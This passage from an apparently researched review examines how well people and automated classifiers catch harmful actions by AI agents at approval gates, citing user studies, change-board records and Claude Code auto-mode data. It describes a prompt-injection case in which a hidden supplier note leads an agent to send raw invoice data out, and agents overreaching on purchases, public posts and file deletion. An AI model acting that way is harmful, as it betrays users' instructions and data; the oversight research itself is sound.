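The rules were meant to block overreach, but they blocked the least. After adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than asking for approval of every action, with a 95% interval from 8 to 32 points. They also blocked 14.5 points less than model review, though that difference was no longer reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants let through 94.1% of the required actions when asked to approve every action and 96.9% with model review. Completion was also high under the rules, although "never" rules automatically blocked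 11 required actions. The rules cut the number of requests by about 40% but didn't reliably save time, because writing them took up part of the time saved. Over months of use, the setup time would matter less.

The main reason is that most of the rules only postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask", which sent the decision back to them later, for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead under the rules, participants had approved 133 themselves when asked. Asking was often sensible because the categories were broad. A "never" on spending, for example, would have blocked the airport ride as well as the lounge pass. But every action in the script involving private data was overreach, and 23 of 35 participants still chose "ask" for that category.

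This explains why the rules did no better than asking people about every action. They did worse because people in the rules group also approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group asked about every action. Selection could explain part of this difference, because cautious people who chose "never" were no longer prompted, which left more lenient people answering. But it can't explain all of it, because the approval rate at the remaining prompts would rise only to about 50% even if the two groups had the same underlying preferences and every action settled in advance was one that the person who set the rule would have rejected.

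People may relax once they have written rules because they feel they have already dealt with the risk, or they may treat a prompt from their own rule as a formality. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and Yan doesn't claim to know which is right. Participants didn't always stick to what they had said earlier. They approved 24 of the 56 prompted actions that were similar to ones they had answered "never" to before the day began.

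Some of these approvals may not be mistakes. Yan counts anything outside the assigned task as overreach, including a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many people would welcome. In the group that had to approve every action, 88% allowed the call, while only 21% let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling. Excluding the call raises that group's catch rate from 60% to about 68%.

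Yan first assigned participants at random, then recruited more only for the rules group because it was small, so 19 of its 35 members were not randomly assigned. Among the 94 usable participants from the first round, the rules group was 25 points below approving everything and 19 below model review. These gaps are slightly larger than in the full sample, so the late recruits don't account for the result.

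The model-review group also illustrates the pattern in the meta-analysis. The model had flagged all seven cases of overreach, but participants approved 46% of them. If the software had blocked everything the model flagged, it would have stopped all the overreach and three of the 11 required actions, for 15 correct outcomes out of 18. The model and participant together averaged about 14.4. This comparison covers one model's judgments of 18 scripted actions, and the average doesn't reflect how much a wrongly blocked action, such as booking a ride to the airport, can matter to a user. Yan also cites AmPermBench, an independent stress test of Claude Code's auto mode, which found that automated permission systems missed some cases of overreach when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

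Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, and none of the rules group's ratings differed reliably from those of the other two groups. People who let through 60% of the overreach felt about as much in control as those who let through 40%.

### Checking without finding the error

Ratings of control and confidence are poor substitutes for measuring the share of defects people catch, even when people clearly try. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills supervise a coding agent. Participants accepted or rejected finished pieces of code rather than single commands. Each participant did six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, failed the automatic checks in two, and had a silent defect in two, meaning it passed the checks but broke a requirement in the task description. The researchers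 warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, but average confidence stayed above 4 out of 5 in both halves of the session. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect.

Participants went beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 cases with silent defects, but they examined a risk specific to the task in only 40. They produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, and in five of those they didn't recognise it. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then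 be zero.

Those who found the defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task on average, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. They also left the keyboard idle for more of that time (62% against 43%), which suggests that they were reading or thinking. A manager who judged diligence by clicks and keystrokes could easily reward the wrong people. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no difference.

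Seeing the agent fail may restore attention for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this result is tentative. If the effect does wear off after one good result, harmless errors planted to keep reviewers alert would have to be frequent. After participants learned how their first three solutions had done, they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, although practice may explain part of the rise. They were just as overconfident as before.

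People who supervise a web agent have the further problem that the agent decides what they look at. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern, a design that steers visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that consents to data sharing. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator, a web agent from OpenAI, doing the other eight. Letting the recording run counted as approval, and skipping ahead counted as refusal.

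Averaged over the 16 tasks, participants avoided the manipulation 72% of the time alone and 85% when supervising the agent, Operator. The paper's text reports improvement on 14 tasks, but the rates it lists show improvement on ten, no change on four and a decline on two. Much of the improvement was also due to the agent. When Operator worked alone, it avoided the manipulation on 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user on the other five. Those five tasks are the closest to an approval gate in this study, and on them supervisors avoided the manipulation 54% of the time on average. The rates ranged from 25% for a site that falsely presented registration as compulsory to 82% for a confusingly worded checkbox, but each is based on only about 11 people.

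Supervisors often avoided harm without noticing the manipulation, because they stopped the task when the agent did something odd, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. Every site in the experiment had a trap, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the same habit would stop a harmless task. Participants said they had noticed nothing manipulative in 66% of the supervised tasks and 59% of the tasks they did alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked and never saw the alternatives. Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why the agent had made its choices. Agents have improved a great deal since 2025, so Operator's own results are out of date, but it isn't clear that people supervising a better agent would look beyond what it picked.

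### Why catch rates differ so much

Wording is the only explanation that has been tested directly. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 unpaid volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Some requests were harmless in themselves and forbidden only because of what had come before. In one, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note gets the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable.

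Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request:

| What the request showed | Catch rate | False stops | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 s |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 s |

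The last version told reviewers that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, and let them decide whether that broke the rule. Its advantage over the plain log is uncertain, since the adjusted difference of 8 points has an interval from 20 points better to 4 points worse. The gap between the first and last rows is much larger. Ordinary prompts are more like the first row than the last. Among the 290 incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

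Better prompts still have drawbacks, which are hard to see when requests are evenly split between safe and unsafe. At the rates in the last row, a reviewer of the earlier example's 1,000 daily actions would catch about 1.5 of the two harmful ones, block about 142 correct ones, and spend more than nine hours on the reviews. Detailed evidence makes sense for a short list of risky actions, where 50 reviews would take under half an hour.

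The human catch rates from the recent experiments line up as follows:

| Experiment | What people judged | How common the bad cases were | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commands that interrupted coding work | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, own rules | Requests under "ask" rules | 52% of requests | 33% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Finished code | A silent defect in one task in three | 39% |
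| Hossain and colleagues, short description | Requests to approve | Half | 45% |
| Yan, model review | Requests the model passed on | 70% of requests | 54% |
| Tang and colleagues, five hardest tasks | Recordings of a web agent | Every task | 54% |
| Yan, approve everything | Every action | 39% of requests | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, organised evidence | Requests to approve | Half | 76% |

Wording can't explain all of the gap between 13.6% and 60%, because Hossain and colleagues' plainest prompt still produced a catch rate three times as high as Anthropic's. The difference in the severity of the errors should have produced the opposite gap, since a clearly dangerous command ought to be easier to reject than $12 of travel insurance. The explanations that follow are inferences, because these experiments differ in many ways at once and none varied the remaining factors separately.

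The rarity of bad actions is probably the largest factor. A tester who has approved 40 harmless commands has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless, while someone who has just seen the assistant try to buy a lounge pass is on guard. Research on visual search supports this. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people looking for tools in simulated luggage scans missed about 7% of them when half the bags contained one, and about 30% when one bag in 100 did. But a proportional drop would turn a catch rate of 60% into perhaps 45%, still far above 14%. In Yan's experiment, more frequent overreach doesn't seem to have helped people catch it, since the group in which 70% of requests were overreach caught slightly less of it than the group with 39%. Frequency may matter mainly when bad actions are very rare.

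What people thought their job was probably also mattered. Yan told participants to make decisions as the assistant acted, as if supervising a new colleague, and Hossain's volunteers were there as reviewers. Anthropic's testers, like most users of coding agents, were there to code, and the prompts interrupted their work. This would also explain why their catch rate was so low even before they had time to tire.

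None of the experiments had real stakes, so real stakes can't explain the gap. Imagined stakes might, because people can easily picture an assistant reading their bank transactions but may find it harder to care about files in a test environment. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants said that the tasks felt low-stakes and so didn't seem to deserve much effort. All of these catch rates might be higher if people had something to lose, but testing that would require an experiment with real stakes.

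For now, the best catch rate to use in the break-even condition is one measured in similar conditions, which for a stream of technical prompts means a rate close to Anthropic's figure. In the invented example of 1,000 actions a day, an operator who catches 13.6% of the harmful ones saves about $327 a day after costs by reviewing everything, and about $424 by reviewing only the 50 riskiest. At the late-session rate of 5%, reviewing everything loses about $17 a day, while reviewing the 50 riskiest still saves about $149. Reviewing the other 950 actions saves money only if the catch rate is above about 26%, so at both rates the short list is the better choice even if it doesn't improve attention.

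## Experiments that make people wait before they decide

If operators approve harmful requests too quickly, an obvious remedy is to make them wait. A delay could give them time to think, or let them form their own answer before they see the machine's.

Time to think matters because people anchor on the first answer they see. They adjust away from it as they consider the evidence, and stop once the result seems plausible. Adjusting takes effort, so people in a hurry stop too early. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) treats an AI's recommendation as such an anchor and predicts that time pressure makes wrong recommendations more damaging.

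Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, express anchoring as a formula. A person judges each possible answer *Y* to be likely in proportion to

P(evidence | *Y*)<sup>α</sup> · P(advice | *Y*)<sup>β</sup> · P(*Y*)<sup>γ</sup>

where P(*Y*) is how likely the answer seemed beforehand. For a perfectly rational person all three exponents equal 1, while an anchored person has a β above 1 and so gives the advice too much weight. Suppose an operator starts out thinking that a command is as likely to be harmful as safe. The evidence on the screen is three times as likely if the command is harmful, and the agent's advice to go ahead is twice as likely if it is safe. With β = 1, the odds are 3 to 2 that the command is harmful, and the operator rejects it. With β = 2, the odds become 3 to 4 and the operator approves. A delay helps if it brings β down.

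Operators who form their own answer before seeing the machine's have something to compare it with, and a disagreement gives them a reason to look again. This requires hiding the machine's answer until they have formed their own. At most approval gates, the request itself contains the machine's answer, so a delay that starts when the request appears comes too late.

### Cognitive forcing

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested both ideas in *To Trust or to Think*. They borrowed the term "cognitive forcing" from medicine. It means adding steps at the moment of decision, such as a checklist or a diagnostic time-out, that make people think.

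Their 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals. For each meal they chose which ingredient to remove to cut the most carbohydrates and what to replace it with. A simulated AI picked out the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the next most carbohydrates. There were six designs, the last three of which used cognitive forcing:

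- **No AI.** Participants decided alone.
- **Explanation.** The AI's suggestions appeared at once, with estimates of how much each would cut carbohydrates and how similar it would taste.
- **Uncertainty.** The same, plus the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure.
- **On demand.** The suggestions appeared only if the participant clicked a button.
- **Update.** Participants decided first, then saw the suggestions and could change their answer.
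- **Wait.** A message said that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestions appeared after 30 seconds.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

If following the AI's wrong choice counts as approving it, cognitive forcing raised the share of wrong choices that people caught from 36% to 52%. A stricter measure also took into account which replacement people chose. By that measure, people followed wrong advice 30% of the time when they saw it at once and 26% of the time with cognitive forcing, a difference that could be due to chance. People without any AI still did far better on the questions the AI got wrong.

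Overall accuracy barely changed. The study doesn't directly report accuracy on the three-quarters of questions that the AI got right, but the averages imply that it fell from about 72% to about 67%. Cognitive forcing therefore seems to have made people reject some good advice as well as bad.

All these results pool the three forcing designs. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the designs, so it isn't clear whether the 30-second wait worked as well as deciding first, or whether the wait alone would have had a reliable effect.

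Participants rated cognitive forcing as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5) but no more difficult. On average they also trusted and liked it slightly less, though these differences could be due to chance. The correlations, however, showed that when the AI was wrong, people did best in the designs they trusted and liked least. Part of this may reflect differences between people, because someone who trusts the AI will follow it into more errors under any design. Still, a company that chose its approval screen by a satisfaction survey could easily pick a worse one.

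People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more. When the AI was wrong, their share of fully correct answers rose from 2% to 11%. Among the other participants it rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance. Those who benefited more also trusted the forcing designs less than immediate advice, while the others trusted both equally.

### More time and slower algorithms

Rastogi and colleagues varied how long people had to wait while the AI's advice stayed on the screen. In their first experiment, 47 people predicted whether students would pass a class, based on ten facts such as absences and past failures. They began with 15 practice cases, during which the researchers told them the AI was 85% accurate. They then judged 36 more cases with the AI's prediction in view. In eight of these, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25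 seconds for each case and couldn't move on until the time ran out.

Participants disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. In the other cases, they disagreed about 10% of the time regardless of how long they had. The extra time therefore seems to have made people better at spotting the reversed predictions, not just more suspicious of predictions in general.

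However, the researchers chose these times after a pilot suggested they ranged from barely enough to plenty. The result is good evidence that rushing people does harm, but weaker evidence for making people wait once they have decided, and only 15 of the 47 said they frequently used all the time available.

A second experiment, with 479 people, tested a policy of giving 25 seconds to cases where the AI had low confidence and 10 seconds to the rest. On low-confidence cases where the AI was wrong, the results were:

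| Condition | Time for these cases | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 s | 61.8% |
| Same time for every case | 18 s | 36.4% |
| More time when the AI was unsure | 25 s | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 25 s | 43.8% |

Giving people seven extra seconds produced a gain of about one percentage point. The gain was larger when the screen also showed whether the AI's confidence was high or low, but no group saw that label without the extra time, so the label may have caused most of that larger gain. Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group that had the AI's help, with no reliable differences between groups.

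People also agreed with the AI's high-confidence predictions less often under the unexplained policy (84% of the time) than when every case had the same amount of time (88%). Rastogi and colleagues suspect that the long waits, which came only with low-confidence predictions, made the AI look worse than it was.

In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) had people do simple visual recognition tasks with help from an algorithm that gave its advice either quickly or after a delay. When the advice was delayed, people followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less. This is more useful than a general rise in suspicion, which would have made people follow both less.

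Interviews suggest how this happened. *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (Park, 2020), a thesis on the same studies, reports that participants often used the empty wait to compare how they and the algorithm each made their estimates. They might not do this after dozens of prompts in one day.

A slow answer can also change how much people trust a system, whatever they do while waiting. In *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020) found that people trusted algorithms less when they responded slowly. Efendić and colleagues explain that people expect prediction to be hard for humans but easy for algorithms, so they see slowness as a sign of care only in humans. With today's language models, slowness may instead increase trust. In *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived as Better*, an article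 about research on AI response times, Neuroscience News warns that people who equate slow answers with good ones may trust slow systems too much. At an approval gate, either effect would change how often operators approve requests without helping them tell good requests from bad.

A pause also doesn't always mean that someone is checking. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) recorded how people used a chatbot while answering quiz questions. Nine participants were inactive for long periods and then typed and deleted text in the chat window, and all nine relied on the chatbot too much. The paper interprets their pauses as real thought. But these users tended to settle their doubts by asking the chatbot again instead of consulting another source, and one reported telling it that they disagreed and then being persuaded by its reply.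 Nobody imposed these pauses, so they aren't a test of imposed delays, but they complicate Dissanayake and colleagues' finding that people who found hidden defects in code left the keyboard idle for longer.

### Delayed approval buttons

The closest experiments to an approval prompt with a delay come from computer security. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, paid people to review online games. One of the game sites, which the researchers secretly ran, showed what looked like a Windows request to install software. The publisher was either "Microsoft" or "Miicr0s0ft". Of the people who started, 2,277 got as far as the request, and each saw it in one of 12 designs. These are six of them, with between 84 and 110 people behind each percentage:

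| Design | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" | Installed from "Microsoft" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 61% | 63% |
| Extra pop-up asking people to look at the publisher | 55% | 68% |
| Publisher in yellow on black | 39% | 65% |
| Animated highlight leading to the publisher | 43% | 70% |
| Same highlight, install button disabled for five seconds | 31% | 60% |
| Install button disabled until the person retypes the publisher's name | 32% | 60% |

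Compared with the plain request, the highlight combined with a button disabled for five seconds halved the share of people who installed the fake software and hardly reduced genuine installations. But the highlight may have produced most of this benefit. Adding the five-second wait to the highlight cut fake installations by 11 percentage points and genuine ones by 10, so the wait may simply have discouraged some people from installing anything.

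A second experiment, in which a game asked for access to files, gave a similar result. Lengthening the block from five to ten seconds lowered consent to the dangerous request from 27% to 19% and to a harmless one from 36% to 24%. Each group had only about 35 people, but the researchers concluded that the extra five seconds didn't seem worthwhile.

Retyping the name led more people to read it, but some still installed the software. Of the 31 people who installed it after retyping "Miicr0s0ft", 23 could identify the publisher afterwards, compared with only nine of the 53 who installed it after the plain request. In pilot tests, people who had noticed the odd name often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software, a mistaken belief that a longer pause wouldn't correct.

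These participants saw the request only once. To test the effect of repetition, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had another 872 people dismiss the same dialog repeatedly, about 22 times for the designs that blocked the button. A line of text that had been counting the dialogs then changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. The first time the instruction appeared, 13% of people followed it with the plain dialog, 59% with the highlight and the five-second block, and 73% with retyping. However, the task involved no security risk, and people who found the blocks annoying had more reason to look for a way to finish early.

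Everyone in that experiment had seen many repetitions, so it couldn't show how much repetition had reduced attention. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues repeated it in *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), adding groups that saw only a few repetitions. With the plain dialog, many repetitions cut the share of people who responded to the change to about a third. Some of the special designs also became less effective, but the two that made people interact with the changing text did not.

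People also get faster at such tasks with practice. In the 2013 experiment, another design made people drag the mouse across the text. The first attempt took a median of 37 seconds, but later ones took less than five.

Only six of the 878 people who began the repetition experiment failed to finish, but participants were being paid for a task of a few minutes. Programmers who use AI agents can avoid the wait more easily by switching on automatic approval, and a wait at every prompt would give them another reason to do so.

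### The proposal by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi proposed measures to protect operators' judgment. They argue that supervising agents wears down the attention and expertise that supervision needs. If developers train agents on what users approve, hasty approvals teach the agents to produce confident plans that are easy to skim, which makes the next review worse.

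Four of the measures add what they call strategic friction:

- **Pre-commitment.** Operators record their own view or decision before they see the agent's recommendation.
- **Delay and choice.** Operators decide whether and when to see the AI's output at all.
- **Reasoning probes.** At high-stakes moments the system asks a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?"
- **Action gating.** The agent needs explicit verification before a consequential step, and may offer several options instead of one to accept or reject.

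Reasoning probes ask for reasons while the operator can still refuse, whereas a reason given after the decision may only justify it. But this position paper does not measure how well probes or any of the other measures work. Pre-commitment and delay-and-choice closely resemble the update and on-demand designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested, whose separate effects remain unknown. The retyping experiments support probes only indirectly. Copying a name forces a person to look at it, but someone who answers the same question thirty times a day could soon have a stock answer ready.

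Pre-commitment would also be awkward with agents, because operators would have to say what they expected the agent to do next before seeing its request. They could do this for a payment, but not for dozens of commands in one coding task. Writing rules in advance for whole categories of action is more practical, but in Yan's experiment the people who did so later approved more overreach when the system asked them. Judging a specific case beforehand may work better than writing rules, but that is not a safe assumption.

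Besides friction, Mitchell and colleagues suggest enforced breaks, rotating operators between tasks, and not letting people who benefit from an action approve it. Employers could also plant known errors and give a break or retraining to operators who miss them. Breaks and planted errors don't depend on operators noticing that they are tired. Mitchell and colleagues recommend using several measures together, but whether their benefits add up is also untested.

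### Which kind of pause works

The evidence is strongest for pauses that include a task, provided the task makes operators handle the information that should decide the case. Retyping produced the highest detection rate after repetition, and designs that made people interact with the text kept working as repetitions increased. However, the designer has to know in advance where the danger will appear. For example, retyping the name of a setup script wouldn't tell operators what the script does.

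The evidence for making people wait before they see the advice is promising but more limited. It consists of Park's result with simple visual tasks and a gain that Buçinca and colleagues measured across three designs, only one of which was a wait. This kind of wait suits decisions that a person could make alone, such as whether to grant a loan, because the system can hold back its answer.

The evidence is weakest for making people wait, with nothing to do, after a request appears. The wait helps people who would otherwise be rushed, but otherwise it may reduce good approvals as well as bad ones. None of these experiments involved an AI agent, so we can only guess how large any effect would be on people's responses to agent prompts.

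In the running example of 1,000 daily actions, each extra percentage point on the catch rate saves $40 a day, but each extra point of false stops costs about $50. A wait that lowered approvals across the board, raising both rates equally, would lose money even before counting the operator's time, which comes to about $83 a day at five seconds per action. On the short list of the 50 riskiest actions, an extra point on the catch rate saves $32 a day and an extra point of false stops costs about $2.40. A 30-second task for each of these requests would cost $25 a day in the operator's time, so it would pay for itself if it raised the catch rate by one point, even if false stops also rose by a point.

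## Records of approval steps in software work

Most of those experiments used people who had nothing of their own at stake, while records of real software work cover people who did. But nobody plants errors in real work, so the records rarely show how many bad actions a reviewer missed.

### Approval boards for software releases

Automated software releases had approval gates long before AI agents. A program can test and install a change to a payment system within minutes, but many companies hold the change until a senior manager or a change advisory board (a committee that reviews proposed changes) approves it.

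The best-known evidence against such boards is DORA's *State of DevOps 2019*. DORA, a research programme at Google, surveyed people who build and run software and grouped them by how often they released software, how long changes took to reach users, how often changes failed and how long repairs took. Respondents whose organisations required this kind of outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group, and the researchers found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

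Their explanation is that slow approval makes teams save up changes and release them in large batches, which do more damage when something goes wrong. They say the data supported this but give no figure. They also found that respondents who clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group, so part of the harm may come from not knowing how to get approval.

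If a board meets once a week, a change that is ready at a random moment waits three and a half days on average. A survey correlation can't show that the boards caused the rest of the gap. DORA notes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals, in which case poor performance led to the boards. Old, fragile software could also cause both slow releases and nervous managers. The researchers checked for effects of industry, company size and experience, but they list no check for the state of the software. They also recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and colleagues, and each respondent described both the approval process and the results.

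The finding on failures is just as hard to interpret. Suppose 20% of changes to a bank's fragile system would fail without an approval board, and 15% fail with one. Suppose also that a newer company with sturdier software and no board has a 15% failure rate. A survey would show no difference between the two, although the bank's board prevents a quarter of the failures the bank would otherwise have.

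This evidence is also getting old. The survey items behind it, listed in DORA's *Survey Questions*, asked people how far they agreed that a senior manager or an external body had to approve changes. In 2023 DORA asked only how long code review took, and in 2024 it asked how long approval took but not who gave it. DORA's current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, still relies on the 2019 result when it advises companies to replace outside boards with review by colleagues and automated tests.

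Records from British finance do not rely on self-reports. King's *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents* reports that the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, analysed more than a million changes that financial firms made to their live systems in 2019. HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that the firms' boards approved over 90% of the major changes the regulator examined, and that some boards rejected none all year. The regulator suggested that boards may act more as "flight control" than as a check on quality, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*.

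The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The changes led to almost 14,000 incidents, or about 1.4 for every 100 changes, and major changes were twice as likely as standard ones to cause an incident. If 3% of major changes were going to cause an incident, a perfect board would approve the other 97%. The boards that rejected nothing are more worrying because they can't have stopped a bad change by refusing it, although expecting a review may have made some teams prepare more carefully.

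### What Claude Code users approve

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests to take a single action, and takes this as a sign that many people click by reflex. The approval rate alone can't establish that, just as the boards' 90% couldn't. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers is stronger evidence, because most of them approved a clearly dangerous command.

Refusals may have become rarer. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier Claude Code approval rate of 93%. If the two figures are comparable, the share of refusals more than halved, but this could be because a better agent made fewer bad requests.

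As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about a percentage point a week. Many of these rules are very broad. A rule that allows every Python command allows anything a Python program can do, including deleting files. Anthropic says that 5% allowed every command and another 43% had rules about as broad as the Python one. Nearly half of active users therefore have a rule that amounts to blanket permission if those are shares of all active users, or about a quarter if they are shares of users with rules.

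At some point, 62% of users had also switched the checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the remaining prompts. These were probably less routine than the ones the rules removed, but people still approved nearly all of them.

When the agent presents a plan, though, users reject it 39% of the time. Many users must therefore be reading the plans rather than approving them by reflex.

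A user who reviews plans and actions with equal care could produce both of Anthropic's figures, because a plan contains many steps and one bad step is enough to reject it. If a plan has 16 steps and the user has a 3% chance of objecting to each, independently of the others, the user will reject about 39% of plans. The two rates therefore don't prove that people review plans far more carefully than actions.

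There are still good reasons to think that review of plans is more genuine. A plan is usually in ordinary language, so the user can compare it with what they wanted. The user also sees it before the work begins, when it is easy to send the agent back. Many rejections are probably requests for a different approach, so the 39% may reflect users steering the agent more than catching unsafe plans.

Reading an agent's plan won't reveal a mistake that appears only in the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a case in which an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because an unquoted tilde means the home directory in a shell. A plan to remove a stray file would have looked fine. People seem best placed to judge whether the agent is doing the right job, and something else has to check whether each command does what the plan says.

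### Results under automated review

In auto mode, when the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a company's live database. Harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

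These rates cover only flagged sessions, so differences in flagging could have created the gap. Suppose manual and automated sessions are equal in number, and 63 of each end in serious harm. If the monitoring flags 1,000 manual sessions but 2,625 automated ones, perhaps because it also picks up attempts that the classifier blocked, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though auto mode didn't reduce serious harm. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to publish how many sessions of each kind it ran and how many it flagged.

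Users also chose their mode, and some chose manual approval because the work was dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts on Anthropic's site, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each step by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more of the work in which severe harm is possible. For this to explain the whole gap, such work would have to be at least 2.6 times as common in the flagged manual sessions. That is possible, but the gap also appeared at every other severity level Anthropic tested, so this is less likely to be the full explanation.

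Session length creates another bias, in the opposite direction. Sessions under auto mode can go on longer without a person involved, so they have more chances to go wrong. Comparing harm per action would be fairer than comparing harm per session.

Anthropic doesn't report how often people agreed with the grading model's scores. If that model resembles the classifier, it may miss the same kinds of harm that the classifier would let through in auto mode.

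Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it published these figures to support a change to its own product. It describes three harmful actions that the classifier stopped inside the company, including commands that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors, but doesn't say how many harmful actions got through. In outside testing, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. This is useful evidence about deliberate attacks, but it doesn't show how auto mode compares with a person doing ordinary work.

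Together with the tester experiment, the session records make it fairly unlikely that auto mode is worse than habitual clicking for routine coding, but they are too weak to support the claim that it cuts serious harm by more than half.

Anthropic says that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests (packages of code changes submitted for others to review), but it doesn't say whether it compared them with other users or with the same users earlier. Keen programmers probably adopted auto mode first and would have submitted more code anyway, while a before-and-after comparison would include any gains from newer models. More pull requests also don't necessarily mean more useful software, and someone has to review them all. A company could measure the effect better by switching randomly chosen teams to auto mode first and comparing them with the rest.

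Vorwerck also reports that the agent works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. This is the least surprising of the figures, because auto mode is meant to remove interruptions. If prompts used to arrive every two minutes, they would now arrive every 18. That saves the operator a lot of attention, but the figure doesn't measure the quality of the work done between interruptions.

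In one of the customer accounts Anthropic featured, an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, started an agent at ten in the evening and found three pull requests in the morning. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May contained a blocked action, which the company sees as proof that the classifier works. But a block rate, like an approval rate, doesn't show how many of the decisions were right. Anthropic also chose which customers to feature, and none of them reported a bad experience.

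On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The published data cover only Claude Code. People who use the other apps may not be programmers, and their agents may do more emailing and booking than coding, so the harm and productivity figures may not apply to them. Two of the featured customers already make an exception for communication with other people. The Nuro engineer reviews comments on colleagues' code before they go out, and a manager at the health company Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to others.

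Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes by hand meets the break-even condition when the possible loss is large, the requests are few, and the reviewer reads them. The engineer at Gusto chooses to check each call by hand when making such changes, which is a much better starting point than a prompt that interrupts him.

### Why people stop reading requests

Most people who stop reading approval requests have reasons, some of them good. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collected 290 public reports between February 2024 and March 2026, mostly from pages where users report software faults. They covered 158 cases of actual harm, 49 demonstrations of an attack and 83 weaknesses that hadn't yet hurt anyone. User review played a part in 105 of the reports, including 80 cases of automatic approval and 31 prompts that told users too little, with a slight overlap between the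 two groups. The reports also show that a safeguard can generate approval requests that make it less effective.

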